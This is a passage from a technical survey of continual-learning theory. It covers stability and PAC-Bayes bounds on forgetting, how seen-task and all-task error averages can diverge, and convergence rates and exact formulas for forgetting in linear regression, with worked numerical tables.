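Zheng and colleagues bound the two gaps using algorithmic stability, the largest change in expected loss on any example when one training example is replaced by another. A training example differs from a fresh one only in having been part of training, so swapping one for the other changes the expected loss on it by no more than the stability value. The average of these changes over all n training examples is the gap between training and fresh error, so the stability value bounds that gap too. For the intra-task gap, they replace an example in task i and compare the models right after training on that task. For the cross-task gap, they make the same replacement but compare the models at the end of the sequence.

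Consider two training runs that make the same random choices and differ in one of the n examples of task i. At each step, stochastic gradient descent picks that example with probability 1/n, and the step can then push the two sets of weights apart by at most 2ηL. Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the weights. At every other step the runs use the same example. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys) and η is small enough, such a step can't push the weights farther apart. After N steps the expected distance is at most 2L/n times the sum of the learning rates, and multiplying by L turns it into a difference in loss:

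$$\text{absolute gap}\le\frac{2L^2}{n}\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\eta_{i,t}.$$

Later tasks use identical data in both runs, so they don't increase the distance, and the same bound holds for the cross-task gap no matter how many tasks follow.

The bound on empirical forgetting has two terms. The first is the product of the old and new tasks' gradients, multiplied by the learning rate and summed over every later step. This term is subtracted, so later training lowers the bound when it moves the weights in a direction that helps the old task. It extends the pairwise interference calculation from single steps to the whole sequence. The second term grows with the squares of the learning rates and with β, which limits how fast the gradient can change.

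The table compares three learning-rate schedules that all start from the same rate c. The values are for task 5 of 10, with 3,550 steps per task.

| Schedule | Gap bound, in units of 2cL²/n | Value | Squared-rate term, in units of βc²L²/2 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | $N$ | 3,550 | $N(T-i)$ | 17,750 |
| Decay that restarts with each task | $1+\ln N$ | 9.2 | $(2-1/N)(T-i)$ | 10.0 |
| Continuous decay, for i > 1 | $\ln\left(1+\frac{1}{i-1}\right)$ | 0.22 | $\frac{1}{iN}-\frac{1}{TN}$ | 0.00003 |

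All the bounds on the gap are inversely proportional to the number of examples. With a constant learning rate, the bound grows in proportion to the length of training. It grows only slightly if the learning rate decays with restarts, and not at all if the rate decays continuously.

Neural network losses are not convex, so two runs can move further apart even when trained on identical data. Zheng and colleagues cover this case for the two decaying schedules, for losses between 0 and 1. The nine tasks after task 1 can multiply the distance between the runs by up to $(eN)^{9c\beta}$ under restarted decay, but only by up to $10^{c\beta}$ under continuous decay. If $c\beta$ were 0.1, these factors would be about 3,900 and 1.3.

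Adding the separate bounds also discards the sign of the intra-task gap. In the first example, the absolute values sum to 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.40, so even perfectly tight bounds on the three parts would give twice the actual forgetting.

### Experiments with image classifiers

Zheng and colleagues tested these predictions on Split CIFAR-100, which has ten tasks, each with ten classes of small photographs. They trained AlexNet, an older image network, for 10 to 100 passes over each task's data, with initial learning rates from 0.001 to 0.1, and ran each setting with three random seeds. For Split MiniImageNet, which has 20 tasks of five classes, they used the deeper ResNet-18 and rates from 0.0001 to 0.5.

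Both decaying schedules generally gave smaller gaps and less forgetting than a constant rate. Under continuous decay, forgetting on Split CIFAR-100 stayed close to zero, but average accuracy was the lowest of the three schedules. This is probably because the learning rate becomes so low that the network can hardly learn anything new. By the schedule's formula, with 3,550 steps per task, the rate is down to c/14,201 when task 5 begins. The lowest initial rates and the shortest training also tended to produce the least forgetting, but did not necessarily improve accuracy. Trends on Split MiniImageNet were similar.

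To isolate the effect of sample size, the researchers trained on 500 to 4,500 examples per CIFAR task but kept the number of updates at 3,550. Both gaps shrank as the number of examples grew, as the bounds predict. A network trained on 500 examples per task used each one nine times as often as a network trained on 4,500, so it had more opportunity to memorize them.

Cao, Cheng and Shen (2026), in *Formalizing Forgetting*, seem to have found the opposite. In their experiments, which also included Split CIFAR-100, networks trained on less data per task had higher accuracy and better backward transfer. But the networks passed over the data only once, so more examples also meant more updates, and the extra updates may explain the result. Taheri and colleagues varied only the amount of data for the later task. Their network learned to separate two handwritten digits from 50 examples and then learned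 another pair. Over 15 runs, training loss on the first pair generally rose less when the network had more examples of the second.

The evidence on gradients is less clear. Under a constant learning rate, the estimated agreement between old and new gradients was large and positive, especially for the earliest tasks, yet the constant rate generally produced the most forgetting. So agreement alone doesn't predict forgetting, and the squared-rate term probably accounts for much of the difference. Gradient episodic memory (GEM), Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method for preventing updates that conflict with stored examples, had the best accuracy and backward transfer under the constant and restarted schedules, but under continuous decay it was about as inaccurate as plain training.

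Zheng and colleagues report the gaps from these experiments as absolute values, so adding them to empirical forgetting doesn't give forgetting on test data. If test loss is above training loss on every old task at both times, the intra-task gap has to be subtracted instead.

### Bounds for distributions over models

Friedman and Meir (2024), in *Data-dependent and Oracle Bounds on Forgetting in Continual Learning*, bound the test loss on old tasks without following the training steps. They use the PAC-Bayes framework, in which training produces a probability distribution over models and the loss is an average over models drawn from it. If Q is the distribution after the old task and Q′ the one after the new task, the bound has the form

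$$\text{old-task test loss of }Q'\;\le\;\text{new-task training loss of }Q'+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q'\,\|\,Q)}{\lambda}+\text{disagreement}.$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far training has moved the distribution, and λ is a positive number that sets the weight of the KL term. The disagreement term reflects how differently models drawn from Q perform on the two tasks. The bound is low if the model learns the new task well, the distribution moves little, and the disagreement term is small.

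These results require a loss with a fixed upper limit and a distribution over models, whereas ordinary training yields a single network. A second group of results, the oracle bounds, also requires that the distributions be Gibbs posteriors, in which a model's probability falls exponentially with its training loss, and that the losses on different tasks not be negatively correlated across models. Conflicting tasks could violate this last condition, because models that do better on one would tend to do worse on the other.

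Friedman and Meir distinguish the final test loss on an old task from forgetting. Turning a bound on the final loss into a bound on forgetting takes care because, as Cao and colleagues warn, the difference between two upper bounds is not an upper bound on the difference. If the true error rises from 0.10 to 0.30, upper bounds of 0.20 and 0.35 are both correct, but their difference of 0.15 is less than the actual forgetting of 0.20. An upper bound on forgetting therefore requires either the earlier error itself or a lower bound on it.

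## Averaging over seen tasks or over all tasks

Seen-task error is a model's current error averaged over the tasks it has trained on so far. All-task error is its current error averaged over every task in the sequence, including those it has not yet trained on.

Hellkvist, Özçelikkale and Ahlén (2023), in *Distributed Continual Learning with CoCoA in High-dimensional Linear Regression*, use one average of each kind. In their linear model, task t has its own correct weights $w_t^*$, and its targets contain noise with variance $\sigma_t^2$. After training on tasks 1 to τ, the model has weights $\hat w_\tau$. Its training error and generalization error are

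$$f_\tau=\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{t=1}^{\tau}\frac{1}{2n_t}\left\|A_t\hat w_\tau-y_t\right\|^2,\qquad g_T=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\left\|\hat w_\tau-w_t^*\right\|^2+\sigma_t^2\right).$$

The rows of $A_t$ are the $n_t$ training inputs of task t, and $y_t$ holds their targets. The first average stops at task τ, while the second always runs to task T, even if the model has trained on only one task. Only the first contains the factor ½, so the two are on different scales.

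Hellkvist and colleagues acknowledge that forgetting normally covers only tasks the model has trained on. They averaged generalization error over all tasks so that it would also track performance on unseen tasks, which they found informative about task similarity. Their exact formula for this error compares the correct weights of each learned task with those of every task on the list, so learning one task can lower the error on similar later tasks.

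### Two differences at once

These two measures use different data and different sets of tasks. If one rises while the other falls, either difference could be the reason. The two-weight model from the previous section illustrates the problem. It learned two tasks from one example each, and both tasks had the same correct weights.

| Average squared error | After task 1 | After task 2 |
|---|---|---|
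| Training data, seen tasks | 0 | 0.12 |
| Training data, all tasks | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Fresh data, seen tasks | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| Fresh data, all tasks | 1.00 | 0.36 |

After task 1, the second row includes the error on task 2's training example, which the model has not yet used. The error rises only in the first row. Either switching to fresh data or averaging over all tasks turns the rise into a fall. Apart from the factor ½, Hellkvist and colleagues' measures correspond to the first and last rows. Those rows differ in both ways, so comparing them can't show that either change alone would have been enough.

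Once the model has trained on every task, τ equals T and both averages cover the same tasks. If they still move in different directions, the difference must come from the data. We can use this to interpret an experiment by Hellkvist and colleagues, who trained a model with 1,024 weights on 16 tasks in order, then repeated the sequence many times. Each task had 32 examples with little noise. The training algorithm, CoCoA, split the weights between two computers, each of which updated its own half.

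When the tasks shared at most half of their correct weights, generalization error rose as training moved through the tasks, but training error fell after the first pass. The researchers describe this as consistent with overfitting, and the size of the model supports that explanation. The 16 tasks have only 512 examples in total, so the model's 1,024 weights can fit all of them at once, including their noise, even though no single setting of the weights is correct for every task. Unseen tasks can't explain the disagreement between the two errors on the repeated passes, because every task had been seen by then.

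A second experiment used 64 weights and 128 examples per task. That gives 2,048 examples in total, far too many for 64 weights to fit exactly. After the first pass, both errors fluctuated around steady levels.

The first pass is harder to interpret because the average for training error adds a task at each stage, while the average for generalization error covers all 16 tasks from the start. A difference between the curves may therefore come from the data, the tasks or both.

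### The example matrix under each average

All-task error is a weighted average of the errors on seen and unseen tasks:

$$\text{all-task error}=\frac{\tau}{T}\,\text{seen-task error}+\left(1-\frac{\tau}{T}\right)\text{unseen-task error}.$$

The same identity holds for accuracy. In the example matrix from the first section, with four tasks, it gives these values:

| Latest training | Seen-task accuracy | Unseen-task accuracy | All-task accuracy |
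|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 50 | 50 |
| task 1 | 90 | 55 | 63.75 |
| task 2 | 86 | 58.5 | 72.25 |
| task 3 | 87 | 58 | 79.75 |
| task 4 | 80 | – | 80 |

At the end of training, the model's average accuracy is at its lowest over seen tasks but at its highest over all tasks.

Seen-task accuracy can hide forgetting because each new task adds a usually high score to the average. When the model learns task 3, seen-task accuracy rises from 86 to 87, although accuracy on task 2 drops by 14 points. When the model learns task 4, the three older tasks lose 11.7 points on average, but seen-task accuracy falls by only 7 points because accuracy on task 4 is 94. Seen-task accuracy also excludes any gains on tasks the model hasn't trained on yet.

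The unseen-task average has a similar problem, because tasks drop out of it as the model learns them. When the model learns task 3, the average falls from 58.5 to 58, even though accuracy on the one remaining unseen task rises from 52 to 58. This happens because the average no longer includes task 3's higher score of 65.

All-task accuracy always covers the same four tasks, so it changes only when the model does. But it combines very different kinds of change. The next table shows the total points gained or lost in each group of tasks. The last column is the sum of the others divided by four.

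| Latest training | Older tasks | Task just learned | Tasks still unseen | Change in all-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| task 1 | – | +40 | +15 | +13.75 |
| task 2 | −10 | +32 | +12 | +8.5 |
| task 3 | −1 | +25 | +6 | +7.5 |
| task 4 | −35 | +36 | – | +0.25 |

In the last row, the model loses 35 points on old tasks and gains 36 on the new one, so all-task accuracy hardly changes. Someone who saw only this average might conclude that training on task 4 had almost no effect.

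All-task accuracy also depends on how many tasks the researchers plan to use. After task 2 it is 72.25, but if the sequence had only the first three tasks, the same model would score 79. In a sequence of 100 tasks, unseen tasks still make up 95% of the average after the fifth. In class-incremental learning, a model may have no outputs yet for later classes, so it gets them all wrong. Its all-task accuracy is then τ/T times its seen-task accuracy, and can rise as it trains on more tasks even if it learns nothing that transfers.

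Another option is to test each task once, just before training on it begins. Evron and colleagues distinguish forgetting from regret, a measure from online learning that averages these next-task errors. In the example, the corresponding accuracies are 50, 60, 65 and 58, with a mean of 58.25. Each score comes from a different version of the model, so the mean does not measure the final model's accuracy.

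### Tasks in random order

How far apart the two averages are depends partly on the order of the tasks. Levinstein, Attia and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization*, study a collection of M jointly realizable tasks. At each of k steps, the model trains on a task drawn at random, usually with replacement, so the same task can come up more than once. With $\tau_t$ for the task drawn at step t, the researchers define

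$$\text{average loss}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\ell_m(w_k),\qquad \text{seen-task loss}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=1}^{k}\ell_{\tau_t}(w_k),\qquad \ell_m(w)=\frac12\left\|X_mw-y_m\right\|^2.$$

All-task error and seen-task error both use training data, so they differ only in the tasks they cover. A task that comes up three times counts three times in the seen-task loss.

Levinstein and colleagues needed the seen-task loss because their training methods don't fit each task exactly, so forgetting measured as a rise in error can be negative. One method penalizes the squared distance from the previous weights, and the other takes a limited number of steps. The researchers considered a measure that can go negative difficult to analyze in the worst case. They also mention an older measure, the change in the model's outputs on old examples, but this can be large even when the outputs have improved. Seen-task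 loss can't be negative, and it falls when later training helps with old tasks.

Levinstein and colleagues say that the two losses are typically close in random orders. One reason is that the seen tasks are then a random sample of the collection. Training on that sample could still lower the error there and leave the rest high, but Evron and colleagues limit how far the averages can separate in the other direction. For models that fit each task exactly, with tasks drawn with replacement, they prove that

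$$\mathbb{E}[\text{seen-task loss after }k]\le 2\,\mathbb{E}[\text{average loss after }k-1]+\frac{\|w_\star\|^2R^2}{k}.$$

Here $w_\star$ is the smallest-norm weight vector that solves every task, and $R$ is the largest factor by which any task's data matrix can stretch a vector.

The proof compares the real training run with an imaginary one that skips a single step. The skipped task is a random draw that the imaginary run hasn't trained on, so the run's expected error on it is the average loss after k − 1 tasks. The two runs differ only because the weights move at the skipped step, and later fits can't push them further apart because each fit is a projection onto the solutions of one task. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared movements over all k steps also add up to at most $\|w_\star\|^2$, so the average per step is at most $\|w_\star\|^2/k$. Multiplying by $R^2$ converts this into a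 bound on the error, and combining that bound with the imaginary run's expected error produces the factor of 2.

A version of the inequality also holds when tasks are sampled without replacement. In that case, the imaginary run has never trained on the skipped task, so the first term on the right becomes twice the expected error on the next unseen task. A model that does well on tasks it is about to learn therefore can't, on average, do very badly on the ones it has already learned.

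A model with no error on the tasks it has seen may still have a large error on unseen tasks, so a low average error over seen tasks does not guarantee a low average over all tasks. After M draws with replacement from a large collection of M tasks, about 37% of the tasks are still unseen.

### Why both errors can remain near 1/k

Levinstein and colleagues use such missing tasks to prove that no training method can guarantee an expected average loss that falls faster than 1/k. Suppose there are k tasks and k draws. All but one of the tasks are identical and involve only the first weight. The remaining task requires the second weight to be either 1 or −1. With probability at least ¼, this task is never drawn, so training gives no information about which value is right. For any method, at least one of the two values then leads to a loss of ½ or more on the missing task at least half the time.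 The expected average loss over all k tasks is therefore at least (¼ × ½ × ½)/k = 1/(16k).

In that case the seen-task loss can be zero, since every task the model has seen is the same. A separate construction, in which forgetting causes the loss, gives a lower bound for seen-task loss. Again all but one of k tasks are identical, but now the rare task depends equally on both weights, and the common one requires the second weight to be zero. The model starts at (1, 0), where its loss on the rare task is 0.25. When the rare task comes up, fitting it exactly moves the weights to (0.5, −0.5) and reduces that loss to zero. The next common task moves the weights to (0.5, 0), and the loss on the rare task rises to 0.0625. If the rare task comes up only once and is not the last draw, the seen-task loss is 0.0625/k.

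The general result allows any schedule of penalties on the distance from the previous weights, and gives a seen-task loss of order 1/k with a probability of at least one in ten. Unlike the bound on average loss, it does not apply to every method. Levinstein and colleagues note that a more elaborate penalty, which stores how the loss on all previous tasks depends on every pair of weights, guarantees zero seen-task loss, though its memory use can grow with the square of the number of weights. The 1/k lower bound on average loss still applies to this method, because information about seen tasks does not help with unseen ones.

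### How fast the guarantees improve

Evron and colleagues proved that fitting a whole task exactly is equivalent to one step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on a related loss, with each task as a training example. Guarantees for SGD's final weights therefore also apply to sequential learning. They used this to show that after $k$ tasks drawn at random with replacement, the expected average loss is at most $2/k^{1/4}$, in units of $\|w_\star\|^2R^2$. Forgetting falls at the same rate. The limit does not depend on the number of weights or the number of tasks in the collection, but it takes 160,000 draws to reach 0.1.

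They also gave the first guarantee for random orders in which no task repeats. Expected loss and forgetting are both at most $7/(k-1)^{1/4}$ in the same units, so a random order alone makes forgetting approach zero as the number of tasks grows. This bound reaches 0.1 after about 24 million tasks. A second bound, which depends on the number of weights, can be far lower in small models.

Levinstein and colleagues came much closer to the 1/k lower bound by using a penalty to limit how much the model learns from each task. A fixed penalty gives a rate of (log k)/k, and a penalty that grows during the sequence gives 1/k. With the growing penalty, expected average loss is at most 20/(k + 1) and expected seen-task loss is at most 87/(k + 1). The larger constant is a result of the proof and does not imply that seen tasks have more error.

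They left open whether training without a penalty could do as well. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (Attia, Schliserman and colleagues, 2025) improved the rate for exact fitting to $1/\sqrt{k}$, for both average loss and forgetting, with or without replacement. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz and SGD with Greedy Step Size* (Dereziński and Dong, 2026) then improved it to $1/k^{3/4}$. The Kaczmarz method solves a system of linear equations by satisfying one equation, or one block of equations, at a time, which is what a linear model does when it fits one task after another. In June 2026, Dereziński and Dong proved the optimal $1/k$ rate in *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm*, so a penalty is not necessary to reach it.

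The table shows these rates without their constants.

| Work | Training on each task | Rate | Value at k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evron and colleagues | exact fit | $1/k^{1/4}$ | 0.1 |
| Attia and colleagues | exact fit | $1/k^{1/2}$ | 0.01 |
| Dereziński and Dong, April 2026 | exact fit | $1/k^{3/4}$ | 0.001 |
| Dereziński and Dong, June 2026 | exact fit | $1/k$ | 0.0001 |
| Levinstein and colleagues | fixed penalty | $(\log k)/k$ | 0.0009 |
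| Levinstein and colleagues | growing penalty | $1/k$ | 0.0001 |

The constants are now reasonable too. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* gives a simpler proof of the 1/k rate, with an upper bound on average loss of roughly 4.5/k in the earlier units. The bound falls to 0.1 after about 45 tasks instead of 160,000. Substituting it into Evron and colleagues' inequality gives an upper bound of 10/k on expected forgetting.

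All these results rely on random draws. *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues, 2025) studies orders that always choose the remaining task on which the model currently has the largest error, or the one that would move its weights farthest. In experiments with artificial regression data and with photographs, these greedy orders reduced the average loss faster than random ones. But the paper also constructs collections of tasks in which a single greedy pass leaves a substantial average loss, however many tasks there are. If tasks can repeat, the loss goes to zero at least as fast as $1/k^{1/3}$.

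Tsipory and colleagues mostly report loss over all tasks, since it equals forgetting, as they define it, after a single pass. Before the pass is complete, the two may differ widely because a greedy order does not pick a representative sample of tasks. They may also differ widely when tasks change gradually. Evron and colleagues observe that many standard benchmarks use random orders, whereas real tasks often drift, so even if the two averages agree on a shuffled benchmark, they may not agree in practice.

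### Three meanings of "unseen"

So far, an unseen task has mostly meant one that comes later in a fixed list. The researchers already have its data and will train the model on it if the sequence continues. They may also use the data before then to choose the order of training. Greedy orders, for example, require the model's current error on every remaining task, although Tsipory and colleagues found that estimates from 1% of the data worked about as well.

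An unseen task can also be a new draw from a distribution over tasks. Baxter used such distributions in a theory of learning from many tasks in 2000, as did Pentina and Lampert in work on lifelong learning in 2014. If Q is the distribution of tasks and $R_D(w)$ is the generalization error on task D, the error over the task distribution is

$$\mathbb{E}_{D\sim Q}\left[R_D(w)\right].$$

This average involves two random draws, first of a task and then of its examples. If Q gives equal probability to each task in a finite list, the average is the all-task error for that list, and a newly drawn task may be one the model has already seen. If Q covers an unlimited variety of tasks, a newly drawn task is almost always unseen, so the seen tasks have almost no weight in the average.

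*Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* allows any distribution over tasks, so its 1/k rate also applies to the expected loss on a newly drawn task, provided that one setting of the weights is best for practically every task in the distribution. When tasks conflict, the limit contains an extra term that grows with the step size and with the strength of the conflict, measured at the weights that are the best compromise between tasks. At a fixed step size, training on more tasks does not shrink this term. Low error on new draws therefore comes from the tasks' compatibility as well as their random order.

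Estimating this error requires held-out tasks drawn in the same way as the training tasks. The number of held-out tasks matters more than the number of test examples in each. If accuracy varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 10 points, an average over four held-out tasks has a standard error of 5 points, even if each task has unlimited test data. The remaining tasks in a list can serve as held-out tasks only if the order is random.

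Finally, an unseen task may be of a different kind from those in the sequence. Suppose a network learns to recognize handwritten digits rotated by 20 randomly chosen angles. After ten angles, the eleventh is a later task in the sequence, and another randomly chosen angle is a new draw from the distribution. Recognizing pictures of clothing is a different kind of task, and the guarantees for random orders do not cover it. The reference set that Paula and colleagues kept outside their task sequence tests for changes in performance on this kind of task, and its result depends on which abilities the researchers include.

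## An exact calculation for seen and unseen tasks

In a linear model with random inputs, the expected error on fresh data has an exact formula for every task, whether or not the model has learned it. Seen-task and all-task error can therefore both be measured on fresh data, so any difference between them comes only from which tasks are included. The calculation follows Lin and colleagues, whose Theorem 4.1 gives formulas for forgetting and for the average error at the end of a sequence of tasks.

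### The linear model

The model has p weights and trains on n examples of each task, with p at least n + 2. Every component of every input comes independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Task t has its own correct weights $w_t^*$, or solution, and its training targets are

$$y_t=X_tw_t^*+z_t,$$

where the rows of $X_t$ are the training inputs and $z_t$ is noise with variance σ². The weights start at zero. As in the model of Evron and colleagues, training fits each task's examples exactly, using the smallest possible change of the weights. Here, however, the solutions may differ between tasks and the targets may be noisy.

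As in the earlier two-weight example, the expected squared error on task i, for fresh inputs and noise-free targets, is the squared distance between the model's weights and the correct ones:

$$L_i(w)=\|w-w_i^*\|^2.$$

Noise in the test targets would add σ² to every score.

The formulas depend on the number of examples per task, n, and the number of weights, p, mainly through r = 1 − n/p. With 50 examples per task and 100 weights, r is 0.5. A larger model has an r closer to 1.

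### What one more task does to the error

Let u be any fixed set of weights. It may be the solution of a task that the model learned long ago, is learning now or has never seen.

The n training inputs of task t span an n-dimensional subspace of the p-dimensional space of weights, and training changes the weights only within that subspace. Let $P_t$ be the projection onto it. Then

$$w_t-u=(I-P_t)(w_{t-1}-u)+P_t(w_t^*-u)+e_t,\qquad e_t=X_t^\top(X_tX_t^\top)^{-1}z_t.$$

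Training on the new task changes the weights only inside the subspace, where they take the values of that task's solution plus an error $e_t$ caused by fitting the noise.

The part outside the subspace is at right angles to the other two, so its squared length adds to theirs. The product of the two parts inside the subspace averages to zero, because the noise has mean zero and doesn't depend on the inputs. The expected squared distance is therefore the sum of the expected squared lengths of the three parts.

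Normally distributed inputs are equally likely to point in any direction. So if a vector doesn't depend on the new inputs, on average a share n/p = 1 − r of its squared length falls inside the subspace and the remaining share, r, falls outside. This applies to both differences, because $w_{t-1}$ depends only on earlier data and u is fixed.

The expected squared length of $e_t$ is σ² times the sum of the diagonal entries of $(X_tX_t^\top)^{-1}$. Each of these n entries is one over a chi-squared variable with p − n + 1 degrees of freedom, and has mean 1/(p − n − 1). Putting the three parts together gives

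$$\mathbb{E}\|w_t-u\|^2=r\,\mathbb{E}\|w_{t-1}-u\|^2+(1-r)\|w_t^*-u\|^2+\frac{n\sigma^2}{p-n-1}.$$

One line in Lin and colleagues' proof has the wrong last denominator, p − n + 1, but their lemma and theorem have the correct one. They state the rule only for solutions of old tasks, although their argument doesn't depend on that restriction. Hellkvist and colleagues derive a similar rule for any fixed target.

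When u is the solution of the task being learned, the middle term is zero. Without noise, learning a task therefore multiplies the expected error on that task by r, which is why the error halved with each task in the earlier example with 100 weights.

### From one task to a whole sequence

Applying the rule t times, starting from weights $w_0$, gives

$$\mathbb{E}\|w_t-u\|^2=r^t\|w_0-u\|^2+(1-r)\sum_{k=1}^{t}r^{t-k}\|w_k^*-u\|^2+\frac{p\sigma^2}{p-n-1}(1-r^t).$$

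The coefficients of the squared distances add up to 1, so apart from the noise, the error on any task is a weighted average of the squared distances from its solution to the starting weights and to the solution of each learned task. After four tasks with r = 0.5, the coefficients are 1/2 for the fourth task, 1/4 for the third, 1/8 for the second, and 1/16 each for the first task and the starting weights.

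The noise term is the same for every u, so noise raises the error on seen and unseen tasks equally. This term grows during the sequence toward pσ²/(p − n − 1), which is about 2σ² for 50 examples and 100 weights but 52σ² for 50 examples and 52 weights. Lin and colleagues' separate formula for the error on the newest task leaves out the factor $1-r^t$, so it overstates the noise term early in a sequence.

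Their formula for the final average error follows when t = T, the weights start at zero and u is each task's solution in turn:

$$\mathbb{E}[G_T]=\frac{r^T}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\|w_i^*\|^2+\frac{1-r}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}r^{T-k}\|w_k^*-w_i^*\|^2+\frac{p\sigma^2}{p-n-1}(1-r^T).$$

Subtracting the formula at t = i from the formula at t = T, and averaging over every task except the last, gives the expected forgetting:

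$$\mathbb{E}[F_T]=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left[(r^T-r^i)\|w_i^*\|^2+\sum_{j>i}c_{i,j}\|w_i^*-w_j^*\|^2+\frac{p\sigma^2}{p-n-1}(r^i-r^T)\right],$$

$$c_{i,j}=(1-r)\left(r^{T-j}+r^{T-i}-r^{j-i}\right).$$

The coefficient $c_{i,j}$ combines two effects for each pair of tasks. Learning the later task, j, pulls the weights toward its solution, which contributes $r^{T-j}$ to the final error on task i. The earlier task, i, also affects the error on task j, but this effect shrinks from $r^{j-i}$ to $r^{T-i}$ by the end of the sequence. The second effect can make the coefficient negative, so forgetting does not always decrease when two solutions are closer together.

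Lin and colleagues checked both formulas with sequences of eight tasks and 50 examples per task. The tasks either all had the same solution or had eight different solutions at right angles to each other. Averages over 300 simulated runs were very close to the predicted curves.

For training on a single computer, Hellkvist and colleagues' formula matches the formula for the final average error, except that they include the noise in the test targets and write n/p as r. Their formula also covers every stage of the sequence, so it already includes the errors on tasks the model has not yet learned.

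### Tasks that are all equally similar

To compare seen and unseen tasks in a simple case, suppose there is no noise, every task's correct solution has length 1, and every pair of solutions has the same inner product ρ. Then ρ measures how similar the solutions are. It is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are at right angles. The squared distance between any two solutions is 2(1 − ρ).

An unseen task's solution is at squared distance 1 from the starting weights and 2(1 − ρ) from every solution learned so far. After t tasks, the expected error on it is therefore

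$$U_t=r^t+2(1-\rho)(1-r^t).$$

For a seen task i, one of the learned solutions is its own, at distance zero. That removes one term from the sum:

$$\mathbb{E}[L_i(w_t)]=U_t-2(1-\rho)(1-r)r^{t-i}.$$

The amount subtracted is the seen task's advantage over an unseen one. It is largest just after the model learns the task, and each later task multiplies it by r. With r = 0.5 and ρ = 0.2, the advantage is 0.8 at first, then 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and after ten later tasks it is less than 0.001. The model's error on a task it learned long enough ago is therefore almost the same as its error on a task it never learned.

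In a larger model, each task gains less from training but keeps the gain for longer. If r is 0.9, the initial advantage is only 0.16 and halves after six to seven more tasks.

Averaging the individual errors gives

$$\text{seen-task error}=r^t+2(1-\rho)(1-r^t)\left(1-\frac1t\right),$$

$$\text{all-task error}=r^t+2(1-\rho)(1-r^t)\left(1-\frac1T\right).$$

The two formulas differ only in the last factor, which is the number of tasks learned so far for seen-task error and the number planned for all-task error. The difference is greatest after the first task and disappears after the last.

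The table gives both averages for r = 0.5 and a sequence of four tasks. The untrained model, whose weights are all zero, has an error of 1 on every task.

| Tasks learned | Seen, ρ = 0.8 | Unseen, ρ = 0.8 | All, ρ = 0.8 | Seen, ρ = 0.2 | Unseen, ρ = 0.2 | All, ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.000 | 1.000 | – | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.650 | 0.500 | 1.300 | 1.100 |
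| 2 | 0.400 | 0.550 | 0.475 | 0.850 | 1.450 | 1.150 |
| 3 | 0.358 | 0.475 | 0.388 | 1.058 | 1.525 | 1.175 |
| 4 | 0.344 | – | 0.344 | 1.188 | – | 1.188 |

### Similar solutions

With ρ = 0.8, seen-task and all-task error both fall throughout the sequence, but from the first task to the last, all-task error falls by 0.306 and seen-task error by only 0.156. All-task error includes the improvement on tasks 2, 3 and 4 before the model trains on them. Seen-task error at first covers only the task the model has just learned, so it starts low and has less room to fall.

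The error on task 1 is 0.500 just after the model learns it, and falls to 0.450, 0.425 and 0.413 as the model learns the other three tasks. If similar tasks kept arriving, the error would approach 0.4. By then the model would have lost almost all the advantage that came from training on task 1, but learning similar tasks would have more than made up for the loss, so the model would do better on task 1 than when it had just learned it.

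The model's error on tasks 2 and 3 does rise slightly after it learns them, by 0.038 and 0.063. The improvement of 0.088 on task 1 nearly cancels these increases, so Lin and colleagues' measure of forgetting is only 0.004.

### Dissimilar solutions

With ρ = 0.2, seen-task error more than doubles, from 0.500 to 1.188, while all-task error rises by only 8%, from 1.100 to 1.188. After the first task, the model is already worse than the untrained model on average over the four tasks. Someone who looked only at seen-task error might miss this and conclude that the model was good after one task and then deteriorated badly.

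The full matrix of errors explains both results:

| Tasks learned | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | **0.500** | 1.300 | 1.300 | 1.300 |
| 2 | 1.050 | **0.650** | 1.450 | 1.450 |
| 3 | 1.325 | 1.125 | **0.725** | 1.525 |
| 4 | 1.463 | 1.363 | 1.163 | **0.763** |

Forgetting is severe. Error on the three older tasks rises by 0.704 on average between the time the model learns them and the end of the sequence. Most of this increase doesn't appear in all-task error, as in the earlier example matrix. When the model learns task 2, error on that task falls by 0.65, while error rises by 0.55 on task 1 and by 0.15 each on tasks 3 and 4. Total error therefore rises by only 0.20, or 0.05 per task.

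Training raises the error on unseen tasks because fitting one task moves the weights away from zero, mostly in directions that are wrong for the others. The formula for $U_t$ shows that the error on unseen tasks is below 1 exactly when 2(1 − ρ) is below 1, which means ρ must exceed 1/2. This threshold doesn't depend on the size of the model or on how many tasks it has learned.

An all-task error below 1 therefore does not show that unseen tasks have benefited. With ρ = 0.4, all-task error after two of the four tasks is 0.925, which is lower than the untrained model's, but the error on each of the two unseen tasks is 1.15. The whole improvement comes from the learned tasks.

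### Low forgetting in very large models

As the number of weights grows, r approaches 1 and forgetting approaches zero. For a fixed number of examples, this happens because the model learns little from the tasks. By Lin and colleagues' own formula, its final error approaches the average squared length of the solutions, which is also the error of a model with all its weights at zero. Lin and colleagues suggest instead that a larger model has a larger memory and can retain everything it learned from earlier tasks.

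For example, with 50 examples per task and 5,000 weights, r is 0.99. After four noise-free tasks with ρ = 0.8, forgetting is −0.012, a slight improvement, but the average error is 0.97, compared with 0.34 for the model with 100 weights. The larger model fits every training example exactly, but 50 examples provide far too little information to determine 5,000 weights.

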